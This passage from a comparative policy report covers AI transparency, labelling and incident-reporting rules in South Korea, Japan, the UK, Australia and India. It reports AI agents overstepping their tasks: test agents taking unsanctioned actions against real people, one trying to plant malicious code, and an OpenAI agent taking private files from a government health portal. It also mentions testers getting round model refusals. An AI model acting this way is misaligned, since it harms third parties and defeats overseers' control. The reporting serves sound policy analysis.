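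In May the ministry proposed the detailed rules for the second part (Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*, 2026). One proposal would create a procedure for confirming which AI products public bodies should consider first when they buy. Another would widen the definition of people who have difficulty accessing AI to include jobseekers, farmers, people in the fishing industry and employees of small firms outside the capital region. Policymakers must give these groups a say. Neither change would require companies to disclose more about their systems.

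Lawmakers introduced a bill on 27 July 2026 that would change the disclosure rules, but it had not become law when Simmons & Simmons described it in August. The current Act puts the same labelling duty on every AI business, so model developers and app makers are unsure who should do what. Under the bill, developers of models and of the interfaces through which other companies use them would add machine-readable marks that follow international standards, and companies that offer the finished app or service would add notices that people can easily recognise.

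This is close to how the EU divides duties on deepfakes. It would also partly address an objection from the US trade group CCIA, which proposed in its comments on the draft decree that deployers should have the duty to give notice, since they deal with the public (CCIA, 2025).

### The first year, and the complaints about the Act

Evidence on compliance is thin because the grace period has removed fines, normally the most visible sign that companies are breaking a rule. The clearest early finding is that businesses did not know exactly what to do. Ten days before the Act took effect, Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported growing calls for a public debate on amending it. When it took effect, the Korean outlet Bizhankook cited critics who found the operating standards and verification arrangements too vague. According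 to Digital Policy Alert, the ministry issued its guideline on the duties of high-impact businesses on 22 January, the same day those duties began.

To prepare, the ministry held more than 70 rounds of consultation with industry, civil society and other ministries before releasing a draft decree in September 2025, according to the legal publisher Chambers. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026), a law review article, describes how the ministry also "recalibrated" the Act through its rulemaking and worked around legislative errors in Article 31. Officials can fix a badly drafted law faster than parliament can, but a company that relies on the fix cannot be certain that a court would accept it.

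American industry groups have made the most detailed objections. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, criticises the Act's broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers", and argues that its thresholds single out foreign firms. The criticism of the definitions is partly fair, because the Act defines AI as the electronic implementation of abilities such as learning and judgement, which could describe a lot of ordinary software. But most of the duties apply only to generative, high-impact or very large systems, so the broad definition creates less work than it seems to.

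The complaint about foreign firms is weaker. Only foreign businesses need a local representative, but a Korean company already has an address where officials can find it. The compute threshold currently applies mainly to American developers because they train the largest models. A Korean company that passed 10^26 would have the same duties.

CCIA also wanted South Korea to recognise companies' compliance with equivalent foreign rules, because redesigning the same notice for each country costs money and confuses users. This makes sense for hidden marks, since files cross borders quickly, and the July bill partly addresses it by referring to international standards. The case is weaker for a hiring or lending system, because a ministry that accepted a foreign regulator's approval would have little evidence of how the system treated Korean applicants.

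Korean campaigners have the opposite worry. A report by the digital-rights group Jinbonet (APC, 2025) describes AI systems in policing, education, welfare and other public services that are unstable, opaque and biased, and that authorities can misuse for surveillance. The Act does little to prevent such misuse because, unlike the EU's, it does not ban any use of AI. An algorithm that ranks people for arrest could be classed as high-impact, but the Act does not forbid it.

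Defenders of the Act can point out that other Korean statutes still apply. Yang notes that the data-protection law gives people a right to know about AI decisions that use their personal data. This right may help a rejected job applicant more than a notice addressed to the employer who bought the software.

### Japan's Act, article by article

Most articles in Japan's Act direct the government. The national government is to support research, share computing facilities and data, train specialists, educate the public and adopt a national AI plan. The prime minister chairs a new AI Strategic Headquarters, and all other ministers are members. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) gives the full text in English.

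Five provisions matter for transparency and accountability:

- Article 3(4) makes transparency in research, development and use a basic principle, because careless or malicious use can lead to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement.
- Article 7 states that businesses which develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures under the Act.
- Article 13 tells the government to write guidelines that follow international norms. Those norms include the G7's Hiroshima Process, which Japan began.
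- Article 16 tells the government to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and to give guidance, advice and information on the basis of what it learns.
- Article 25(2) lets the headquarters ask private parties for cooperation when it finds this particularly necessary.

No article of Japan's AI Act sets a fine or lets an official order a company to hand over documents or withdraw a product. The Act does not mention naming companies in public either, though many summaries say the government can do so. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* calls this a "name and shame" mechanism and the only sanction in the Act, and Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* describes public disclosure as an option. The power rests on Article 16, under which the government may "provide information" and "take other necessary measures", and on the official outline, which includes announcements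 to businesses and citizens. A company that objected to the publicity could argue that Parliament never clearly authorised it.

The guidelines are more concrete than the Act. They cover internal AI governance, safety and operational risks, the transparency of AI output, and information for users (Clifford Chance, 2026). They also recommend considering the owners of copyright and other data rights, especially when using training data. Clifford Chance finds that many of these elements correspond broadly to the EU's duties for providers of high-risk systems. A Japanese manufacturer that follows the guidelines will therefore have done some of the work it needs for the European market, although no Japanese authority can punish it for following them only in part.

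### How voluntary guidance acquires force

Japanese ministries have long steered industry through administrative guidance, which is advice that companies may legally ignore. Companies usually follow it, partly because they will later need a licence, a subsidy or a favourable inspection from the same ministry. A bank that ignored its regulator's advice on AI lending would risk damaging a relationship that matters more to it than the software.

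Courts may add to the pressure to follow the guidelines. The legal publisher Law.asia expects judges to increasingly treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care in damages suits under the Civil Code. If they do, a hospital that ignored the guidelines would find it harder to defend itself against an injured patient. Japan also has binding laws that apply to AI as to any other technology, including the Act on the Protection of Personal Information.

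Buyers can also enforce the guidelines through contracts. Article 4(2) commits the national government to using AI in its own administration, so ministries buy AI as well as advise on it. A ministry can write the guidelines into a contract, so that a supplier that breaks them also breaks the contract. Private buyers can do the same. In February 2025, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published a clause-by-clause checklist for AI development and service agreements.

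All of these pressures depend on a company's ties to Japan, so they work best on a large Japanese company with a regulator, a reputation at home and government contracts. A foreign developer that sells to the Japanese government has a contract to protect, but one that offers its chatbot directly to the public may have no Japanese licence and no Japanese customer large enough to make demands. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act applies mainly to domestic actors and has no reach abroad.

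### If a foreign developer refused to explain a failure

Suppose hospitals in both countries use an American company's software to decide which patients a doctor should see first. The software ranks several seriously ill people as low priority, some of them die, and the company refuses to explain the rankings.

South Korean officials would have a legal route. The Act covers foreign companies whose systems affect Korean users, and this software would very probably count as high-impact. The company should already have documents on its safety measures and a plan for explaining the software's results. If it has no Korean office but passes one of the three thresholds, its local representative must respond to the ministry. If the company still refused, the minister could order it to correct the breach or suspend the service.

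Suspension would be a stronger threat than a fine, because $21,000 would mean little to such a company and the ministry has promised not to impose fines before January 2027. But suspending the software would also take it away from every Korean hospital that relies on it, so a minister might hesitate. If the company were too small to need a representative, officials would have to write to its head office, which might not answer.

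In Japan, the government could study the deaths under Article 16, ask the company to cooperate, and publish what it learned, but it could not use the Act to compel an answer. Its strongest move would be to advise the hospitals, which would probably stop using the software if the health ministry recommended doing so. Bereaved families could sue the hospital or the company and cite the guidelines as a standard of care, but they would have no explanation of what went wrong.

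The two countries would differ less if the product were a general chatbot that gave people dangerous medical advice at home. Japan would have no hospital to advise, and South Korea might have no high-impact system to inspect, because its health-care category covers systems for providing and using health services and may not include a general chatbot. If the chatbot were also too small for the safety duties of Article 32, the company's main duties in South Korea would be to tell users that they were dealing with AI and to label the answers, neither of which requires explaining the advice.

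## The United Kingdom and Australia: state testing, and new rules after an incident

Neither the United Kingdom nor Australia has a law on frontier models, but British officials test some of the strongest models before release, with the developers' permission. Australia's government relied on general law until November 2026, when it proposed a regulator and binding duties after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website.

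### Testing by agreement

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and more than 100 technical specialists now work there. Under voluntary agreements, the main developers give them access to new models before release, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. They measure what a model can do, for example in a cyberattack, and look for ways around its safeguards. They can also turn off filters that the developer leaves on for the public.

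The institute publishes reports on trends in AI capabilities, advice for other testers, and some findings on particular models. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, quoted in EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the institute found several ways to get the model to answer requests it should refuse. The institute also briefs ministers. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in late November that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it called this highly uncertain.

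In September 2026 the institute lost access to some models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that later that month the White House asked both companies to hold back their next models until American officials had tested them. The White House reversed its position in October after British lobbying, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, then confirmed in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long this would last, Narayan told reporters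 that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The other weakness is that the institute cannot delay a release after a bad result, and no AI law lets ministers do so either. If it finds, a week before a release, that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, it can still tell the developer, warn ministers or publish the finding. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act if officials and the company disagree about safety.

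Cooperation also has advantages, since a company may be more willing to switch off its filters for a partner than for an inspector who could fine it. That is a good reason to keep testing apart from enforcement, and the committee wants a separate regulator to enforce the rules. A legal right to test would not have fully solved September's problem, because an American company might still have followed a request from its own government. Britain would also need the power to keep an untested model off its market.

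### When the tester has an accident

In August 2026 the institute had to report an incident in its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models were given a hacking challenge on a simulated network, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

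The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of anything. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider this choice as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. Its general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The institute has promised tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable.

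The institute's account gives readers enough detail to judge the result. It states the number of runs for each of the two models, so readers can work out that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The institute also gives reasons to be careful with that figure. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and it is unclear when the agent understood that its targets were real. Readers would have had neither the rate nor these caveats if the institute had said only that "an incident occurred during testing."

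The institute also told GitHub, where most of the activity took place, and contacted other people affected. It plans an outside review by METR, and the two were still working out the scope when the institute published. Because no law governs incidents of this kind, the institute decided for itself how much to disclose, as a company would have done.

### The register of government algorithms

Britain has a more routine form of disclosure for AI that the state uses. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which dates from 2021, a public body fills in a template for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. The record explains what the tool does, why the body uses it, what data it relies on and how staff supervise it. Anyone can read the records on the government's website, GOV.UK.

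The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024, but through policy rather than law, so a department that publishes nothing faces no fine. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had appeared by January.

Even a complete register would serve journalists and researchers better than the people the tools affect. Someone whose benefit claim an algorithm flags for investigation is not notified, and would have to guess which record to look for. *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, a Turkish news report from TRT Haber, describes a joint parliamentary committee's call for a new AI law. The law would require organisations to inform people when an AI system significantly affects them, and an independent regulator could impose penalties.

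### The promised AI bill

Labour came to power in 2024 with a manifesto promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". According to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), the government agreed in January 2025 that AI needed its own legislation and said it would shortly consult on binding rules and put the institute on a statutory footing. That December, the LabourList opinion piece *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that no bill had appeared. In a letter to the chair of the Commons committee on 23 September 2026, Narayan (2026) promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

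The committee's report, published on 18 November, calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. It identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including no legal power to see models or stop a release, no mandatory incident reporting, and insufficient protection for whistleblowers. Developers told the MPs they would not release an unsafe model, but the MPs also heard that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it.

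The proposed regulator could demand independent verification of a company's claims, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. It could also pause dangerous training and testing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The safeguards would apply while a company is still developing a system, which would avoid a dispute like the EU's over models that escape from a test.

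On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Under its principles, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how developers manage those risks. 10 Downing Street's account of his remarks, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, mentions no AI bill. International rules would suit a country that imports most of its frontier models, but President Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in AI. The committee had already warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

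The nearest thing to legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October. It would require essential services such as health, energy and water, as well as data centres and managed IT providers, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. 10 Downing Street describes the bill as being about the organisations that come under attack, so a hospital would have to report that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but the company that built the agent might not have to report anything. Ministers are considering whether to require reports of near misses as well. The bill also leaves out government services, but the government has promised to review whether to include them after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled.

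### Australia's plan without guardrails

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian government abandoned the mandatory guardrails it had proposed for high-risk systems. It decided to rely on existing privacy, consumer and workplace-safety law, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. It also gave A$30 million to a new AI Safety Institute, which could advise but had no statutory powers.

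This went against earlier advice. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reported that in 2024 a Senate committee had called for an AI law that would classify general-purpose models as high-risk and put stricter testing, transparency and accountability duties on their developers. In August 2025 a study asked 64 specialists in AI and public policy about five threats, and the vast majority found current law inadequate for all of them, according to EIN Presswire. Its lead author, Greg Sadler, accepted that the aviation regulator was the right body to handle AI in aircraft, but was concerned that nobody was in charge of the broader risks from general-purpose models.

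Experts disagreed about the plan. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the decision to look for specific gaps in the law before writing new rules, because AI has so many uses. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, thought existing law did not fit the autonomy of AI agents, and likened the approach to using road rules to regulate drones. Six months later, Australia had an incident involving an AI agent that could test her view.

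### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had assigned it to collect Australian public health data. It visited three government websites and took both published material and private files containing general Medicare data, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

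OpenAI noticed the breach in August. In September Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but OpenAI did not formally notify the government until a week later, in an email to a low-level public inbox. The public learned of the breach in late September.

Nobody has faced charges. In early November the Australian Federal Police said that they had received no formal report of a crime, had opened no investigation and saw no need for further action "at this stage", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but no court or police investigation has tested that claim. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because the agent had broken no law. He called the incident completely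 unacceptable, though its direct effects were minor.

The government had already changed its mind about legislation before OpenAI told it about the breach. Albanese promised national AI standards in July, and parliament set up a joint committee on AI in August. The breach made reporting duties and independent checks much more urgent. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee in October and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

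### The rapid review and the proposed regulator

On 10 November the government released the 18 recommendations of a rapid review by several agencies and accepted all of them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an Australian law firm's analysis, describes those most important for disclosure. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reports, within a fixed time, of misaligned behaviour by AI systems and of cyber incidents involving agents. It also recommended exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. By accepting these recommendations, ministers promised to work on the options but not to legislate each one.

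The review also suggested criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if an AI model it had developed did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. In the Medicare case, prosecutors would have to show what a person knew or intended, which is difficult because nobody seems to have told the agent to break in. The new offence would avoid this difficulty, though much would depend on what a court considered reasonable.

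The same day, ministers announced that they would write mandatory protections into the planned AI Standards. Any frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from its models
- allow independent evaluation of the models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
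- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt to updated standards and rules

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The duties will not be law until parliament passes the standards, which the government expects to introduce in 2027 after publishing more detail by the end of 2026.

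The joint committee's final report followed in late November with 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. The committee wants evaluators with "employee-like access" inside frontier companies, and clear deadlines for incident reports. It would also extend "limited-use" protection. If a company reported that its agent had entered a bank's systems, the regulator could not use that report to penalise the company, but could penalise it using evidence from an independent investigation. A company therefore has less to lose by reporting early, although victims may feel that it has been treated too leniently.

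Australia may have some leverage that Britain lacks, because its government is trying to attract companies to train their models there. In its first advice to Albanese, in October, the committee proposed giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training in Australia. The condition would not cover a model trained in California, so the committee suggests companies training offshore could meet the evaluation requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.

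A binding transparency rule under Australian privacy law starts on 10 December 2026. It will require organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. The rule covers banks and employers, and has little to do with frontier models.

### What the standards still have to define

The November announcement leaves open which companies count as frontier developers. The test could be training compute, a model's abilities, revenue or something else. It also leaves open how much access evaluators would get, how large the penalties would be, and whether directors could be personally liable.

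The definition of an incident may matter most. A law that covered only serious harm would leave out the Medicare breach, which Albanese called minor, while one that covered every unexpected action by an agent could bring the regulator more reports than its staff could read. The government must also define "rapidly" in hours or days, and decide whether to count the time from when an incident happens or from when the company discovers it. In the Medicare case, that choice would have moved the deadline by at least six weeks.

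The Australian Computer Society has asked where the government will find people capable of testing the models and investigating incidents. The plan does not yet include an answer. Britain has needed more than 100 specialists for testing alone.

### Disclosure law or better security

Many people in the Australian debate have read the Medicare breach as proof that the country needed a disclosure law. Events after August support this view. OpenAI knew about the breach before the government did, and eventually reported it to an inbox that nobody senior was watching. With a legal deadline and a designated office, the government would very probably have learned of the breach weeks earlier. Officials could have used that time, because the agent had also reached other federal and state data repositories, according to iTnews, an Australian technology news site.

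From 18 June until August, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, so a reporting duty would have achieved nothing during that time. Only better monitoring by the company could have shortened the delay. The proposed standards would address this through the duty to maintain security controls. OpenAI told the committee that it had since added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model goes online without permission.

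The other reading is that better government IT security would have mattered more. The portal was an older system, and in May, weeks before the breach, the Department of Home Affairs told agencies that frontier AI made old systems and weak security practices more dangerous. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* described the advice as a call to fix long-neglected fundamentals. On 22 June, four days after the agent entered the portal, the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States repeated much of it, according to ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026). Home Affairs ordered a stocktake of weaknesses across government systems, due by March 2027, only after the breach became known.

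This is the stronger of the two readings for preventing a break-in. A well-configured system keeps out stray agents as well as criminals and foreign spies, who do not file incident reports. Britain's experience suggests that old weaknesses can be found and fixed at scale. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that two government pilots used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments, and that a central monitoring service cut the average time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

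But security also has limits. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that attackers now exploit a newly found flaw within about 10 hours, down from about two and a half years. Few agencies can repair an old system that fast. Even with stronger defences, only OpenAI could have explained to ministers why an agent with an ordinary research task went after private files.

Australians cannot weigh the two readings properly because the government has not published the full review, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. Without it, outsiders cannot check how the agent got in or whether the May advice would have stopped it. Marles said the review shows that the country already has "really good" cybersecurity protections, but that is hard to reconcile with a government-wide search for weaknesses. The British institute, by contrast, published a technical report on its own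 failed test, including the faults in its set-up.

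## India: voluntary guidelines and compulsory labels

Like Britain and Australia, India has no law on frontier models, and it has no general AI statute like South Korea's. In November 2025 the government published voluntary guidelines for organisations that develop or use AI. Three months later it made labels compulsory for realistic AI-generated audio, images and video. Platforms that host deepfakes now have to meet deadlines of a few hours, while the companies that train the underlying models are subject to mostly voluntary guidance.

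### Seven principles and no new law

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) appointed a committee, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran of the engineering institute IIT Madras, to draft the guidelines. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) sets out seven principles, or "sutras": trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness, accountability, systems that people can understand, and safety and sustainability. The committee uses "innovation over restraint" to mean that, all else being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over caution.

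The committee saw no need for a separate AI law "at this stage", mainly because existing laws cover many of the risks. For example, someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person can be prosecuted under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. The committee also wanted to avoid burdening a young industry and to see evidence of harm in India before the government decided which risks needed new rules.

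The committee did find gaps in the law. It wanted the government to review the law against sex selection, because AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. It also wanted Parliament to clarify who is liable when an AI system causes harm. Online platforms are not normally liable for what their users post, but the committee doubted that this immunity extends to many systems that generate content themselves.

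The committee also relied on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which governs the use of personal data to train AI models. But the Act was not yet in force when the guidelines came out, because the government had not issued the rules needed to apply it. The government issued them later that month and gave companies 18 months to meet most of the duties. The committee left open how far developers may train models on personal data that is already public.

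### What the guidelines ask of companies

The guidelines ask companies to publish reports on the risks their systems pose to people in India, and to share any sensitive parts with regulators in confidence. They also ask organisations that deploy AI to set up a complaints channel that is easy to find, works in several languages and responds within a reasonable time. The committee recommends making such channels mandatory, but the guidelines cannot require them.

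The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents. Companies, public bodies and individuals could report harm to it, and regulators could run local databases that feed into it. Organisations could report in confidence and without the threat of penalties. The database would be separate from the complaints channels, so a patient misdiagnosed by a hospital's software could report the case to help officials spot a pattern, but would have to ask the hospital for a remedy.

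The committee recommended that people be able to review and override the output of autonomous systems at critical decision points, before it causes harm. It recognised that this would not work for high-speed share trading, where a person cannot keep up, and suggested automatic circuit breakers instead.

An AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across ministries, a committee of experts would advise it, and the AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards. Sector regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India would continue to enforce the law in their own fields. Mint's *AI governance* (2026) reports that MeitY set up the expert committee and the governance group, renamed the AI Governance and Economic Group, in April 2026.

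### Compulsory labels and short deadlines

The binding rules on deepfakes amend the 2021 rules for intermediaries, companies that store or pass on other people's content. MeitY issued the amendments on 10 February 2026, giving companies ten days to prepare before they took effect on 20 February (Hogan Lovells, *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*).

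The rules cover audio and visual material that AI or another algorithm has created or altered so that it looks real. They do not require labels on a chatbot's written answers, whereas China's labelling rules cover text too. The duties depend on what a company does:

- An intermediary whose tool creates or alters such material must label it prominently, or add an audio notice if it is sound. Where technically feasible, it must also embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier that points to the tool. According to JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), nobody may strip the labels out.
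- A social media platform with more than 5 million registered users in India must ask users, before they publish, whether their content is synthetic. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2026), a law firm, explains that the platform must then use automated tools or similar means to check the answer.
- Large platforms must also make reasonable efforts to detect depictions of rape or child sexual abuse, and exact copies of material that they have already removed.

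The amendments also gave platforms less time to act. MeitY's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*, lists most of the changes, and *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) gives the new time limit for ordinary complaints.

| Reason for acting | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Order from a court or the government | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, intimate images or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
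| Other urgent requests for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Ordinary complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

A company that breaks the rules may lose its immunity for what its users post, so that people could sue it over that content. The rules set no fine, but for a platform with hundreds of millions of users, losing immunity could cost far more than a fine under South Korea's Act.

### One deepfake, from upload to removal

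Suppose a man in Jaipur uses an app to put a former classmate's face into a nude video and uploads it to a large platform.

The app should have refused, because the rules prohibit such content even when it is labelled, and they require reasonable technical measures to prevent it. But the man may have used a model he downloaded and ran on his own laptop. In that case no company could have refused his request, and the video may carry no label or metadata.

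When a user uploads a video, the platform asks whether it is synthetic. If the user lies, the platform's software has to detect that the video is synthetic. If it doesn't, the video appears without a label and other users may think it is real.

The woman finds the video that evening and complains to the platform, which now has two hours to remove it. She does not need a court order or a lawyer. The platform must then look for exact copies, but a cropped or screen-recorded version may not count as "exactly identical".

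If the platform does nothing, she can go to the government's Grievance Appellate Committee or to court. A court order would give the platform three hours to comply, and if it still refused, she could sue the platform as well as the man. The police could use any metadata to find the app that made the video, and the app's records might lead them to him.

The company that trained the model never has to explain why the model could produce the video. The rules give the woman a quick way to get the video taken down, but neither she nor the regulator would learn from them whether the developer had ever tested the model for this kind of misuse.

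### A plan for audits in banking

Finance might be the first sector where the government asks for more evidence than a label. In August 2025 a committee set up by the Reserve Bank of India, which regulates the country's banks, published its report on the "responsible and ethical enablement" of AI, known as FREE-AI. The report proposed that banks and other regulated financial firms audit their AI systems. An audit could show that a lending model rejects applicants from certain districts more often than their repayment records justify.

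The report's audits become compulsory only if the Reserve Bank writes them into its instructions to banks. In the national guidelines, MeitY's committee adapted the report's seven principles for every sector, and left the Finance Ministry and the Reserve Bank to apply the guidelines to financial firms.

The FREE-AI committee also called for a "tolerant" approach to a firm's first or one-off error. This could encourage banks to admit mistakes, which is also why the incident database would not punish those who report. But a faulty model's refusal harms a borrower just as much when it is the bank's first mistake. MeitY's committee noted the proposal without fully endorsing it, and stressed that "rule of law is paramount".

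### Why platforms carry the heavier duties

*India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (Hairsine, 2026) reports that about a billion people in India are online. The AI harm they are most likely to encounter is a fake video or a cloned voice. MeitY's committee called deepfakes a "growing menace" and noted that they harm women most. Platforms are the obvious place to act, because they already have staff in India and want to keep their legal immunity.

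The government's other main aim is to get AI to more people. It subsidises computing power for researchers and start-ups, and wants AI services that work in many Indian languages and build on existing public systems such as Aadhaar, the national digital identity scheme, and the payment network UPI. The guidelines suggest building legal requirements into such systems, so that software enforces them automatically. Hidden metadata on a synthetic video is a simple example of this "techno-legal" approach.

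Strict duties on model developers would fit these aims less well. The state is subsidizing several Indian companies that are training models, and the most capable models come from abroad. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, IT ministry sources said that India had no reason to pause its work because "we are not at the frontier end of it", according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They added that companies must already report such incidents as cyber incidents, and that the ministry was tightening the deadlines and required content for these reports.

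This order of priorities leaves India dependent on what foreign companies choose to disclose about their models. India's use of cyber-incident reporting is typical of the countries that Schwab and colleagues mapped, where AI incidents are often reported through channels that governments built for other purposes.

The AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in Delhi in February 2026, reflected the same priorities. The government organised it around three themes, "people, planet and progress", according to a background paper from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. Frontier companies and Indian developers voluntarily committed there to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, and to strengthen the evaluation of models in different languages and cultural settings. Usage data could show officials which jobs are changing, and tests in Hindi or Tamil could reveal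 failures that English tests miss. Neither commitment covers incidents or dangerous capabilities.

### Who is left without redress

Critics of the voluntary approach argue that it leaves people without recourse when an AI system harms them. The woman in Jaipur can have a video removed within two hours, but a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool may not know that the employer used one. If the employer ignored the guidelines and set up no complaints channel, the applicant could not report that to anyone.

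The government replied to this kind of concern in December 2025, saying that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" and that sector regulators remain responsible for enforcement (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The point about regulators is stronger, because voluntary guidelines cannot forbid anything. Regulators can act when AI breaks an existing law, so a bank's customers are better protected than people in sectors with no strong regulator. But anyone relying on existing law still has to show what the system did, and no general rule in India requires a company to tell them.

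### Labels, takedowns and free speech

Critics of the labelling rules, by contrast, say they are too strict. Bordoloi (2026), in *The 3-Hour Countdown*, described a "free speech firestorm" on the day they took effect. Singh explains that with so little time for human review, platforms may rely on automated systems that also remove parody, satire and political commentary. Users have little chance to object before their posts disappear. The law firm Freshfields also asks how platforms will meet the two-hour limit.

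A case in the Delhi High Court may test the rules. The legal news site LiveLaw (2026) reports that it has asked the court to restore two of its Instagram videos, which are about Supreme Court proceedings and are no longer visible in India. It is also challenging compulsory automated blocking under the rules. On 19 November the court issued notice, requiring the other side to respond. It has not yet decided the case.

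The government has made several concessions and defences:

- It dropped a requirement in its October 2025 draft that a label cover 10% of an image, and now asks only for a prominent one.
- The final rules exempt routine edits made in good faith. In ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling*, the ministry adds that AI-assisted educational material needs no label if it does not mislead.
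- Since November 2025, separate safeguards have applied to removal orders. Digital India, a government programme, says that they make removal "transparent, proportionate and accountable".
- Officials say that the old limit of 36 hours was too long once a video had gone viral.

These replies largely answer the objection to labels, which leave the content online and tell viewers something useful about it, but they do less to answer the objection to fast removal. A two-hour deadline is easy to defend for intimate images, since the harm spreads quickly and very little legitimate speech is at stake. It is harder to defend a three-hour deadline when the government orders the removal of a satirical video of a minister, because the government may have its own reasons for wanting the video gone. A written reason for the order helps the video's creator only if she can challenge the order in time to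 matter.

In the spring of 2026 the ministry proposed further requirements. According to Mondaq's *India Tightens Oversight On AI-Generated Content Under IT Rules*, labels would have to remain visible for the whole length of a video, and intermediaries would have to comply with the ministry's written advisories and guidelines. The second change could matter more, since it would let the ministry add detailed duties without amending the rules each time. The ministry took comments on the draft until 7 May.

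### The delayed consultation paper

The government has also begun to reconsider whether guidelines are enough for AI companies. In April the new governance group was preparing to argue for a single legal framework covering developers of large language models and chatbots, according to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026).

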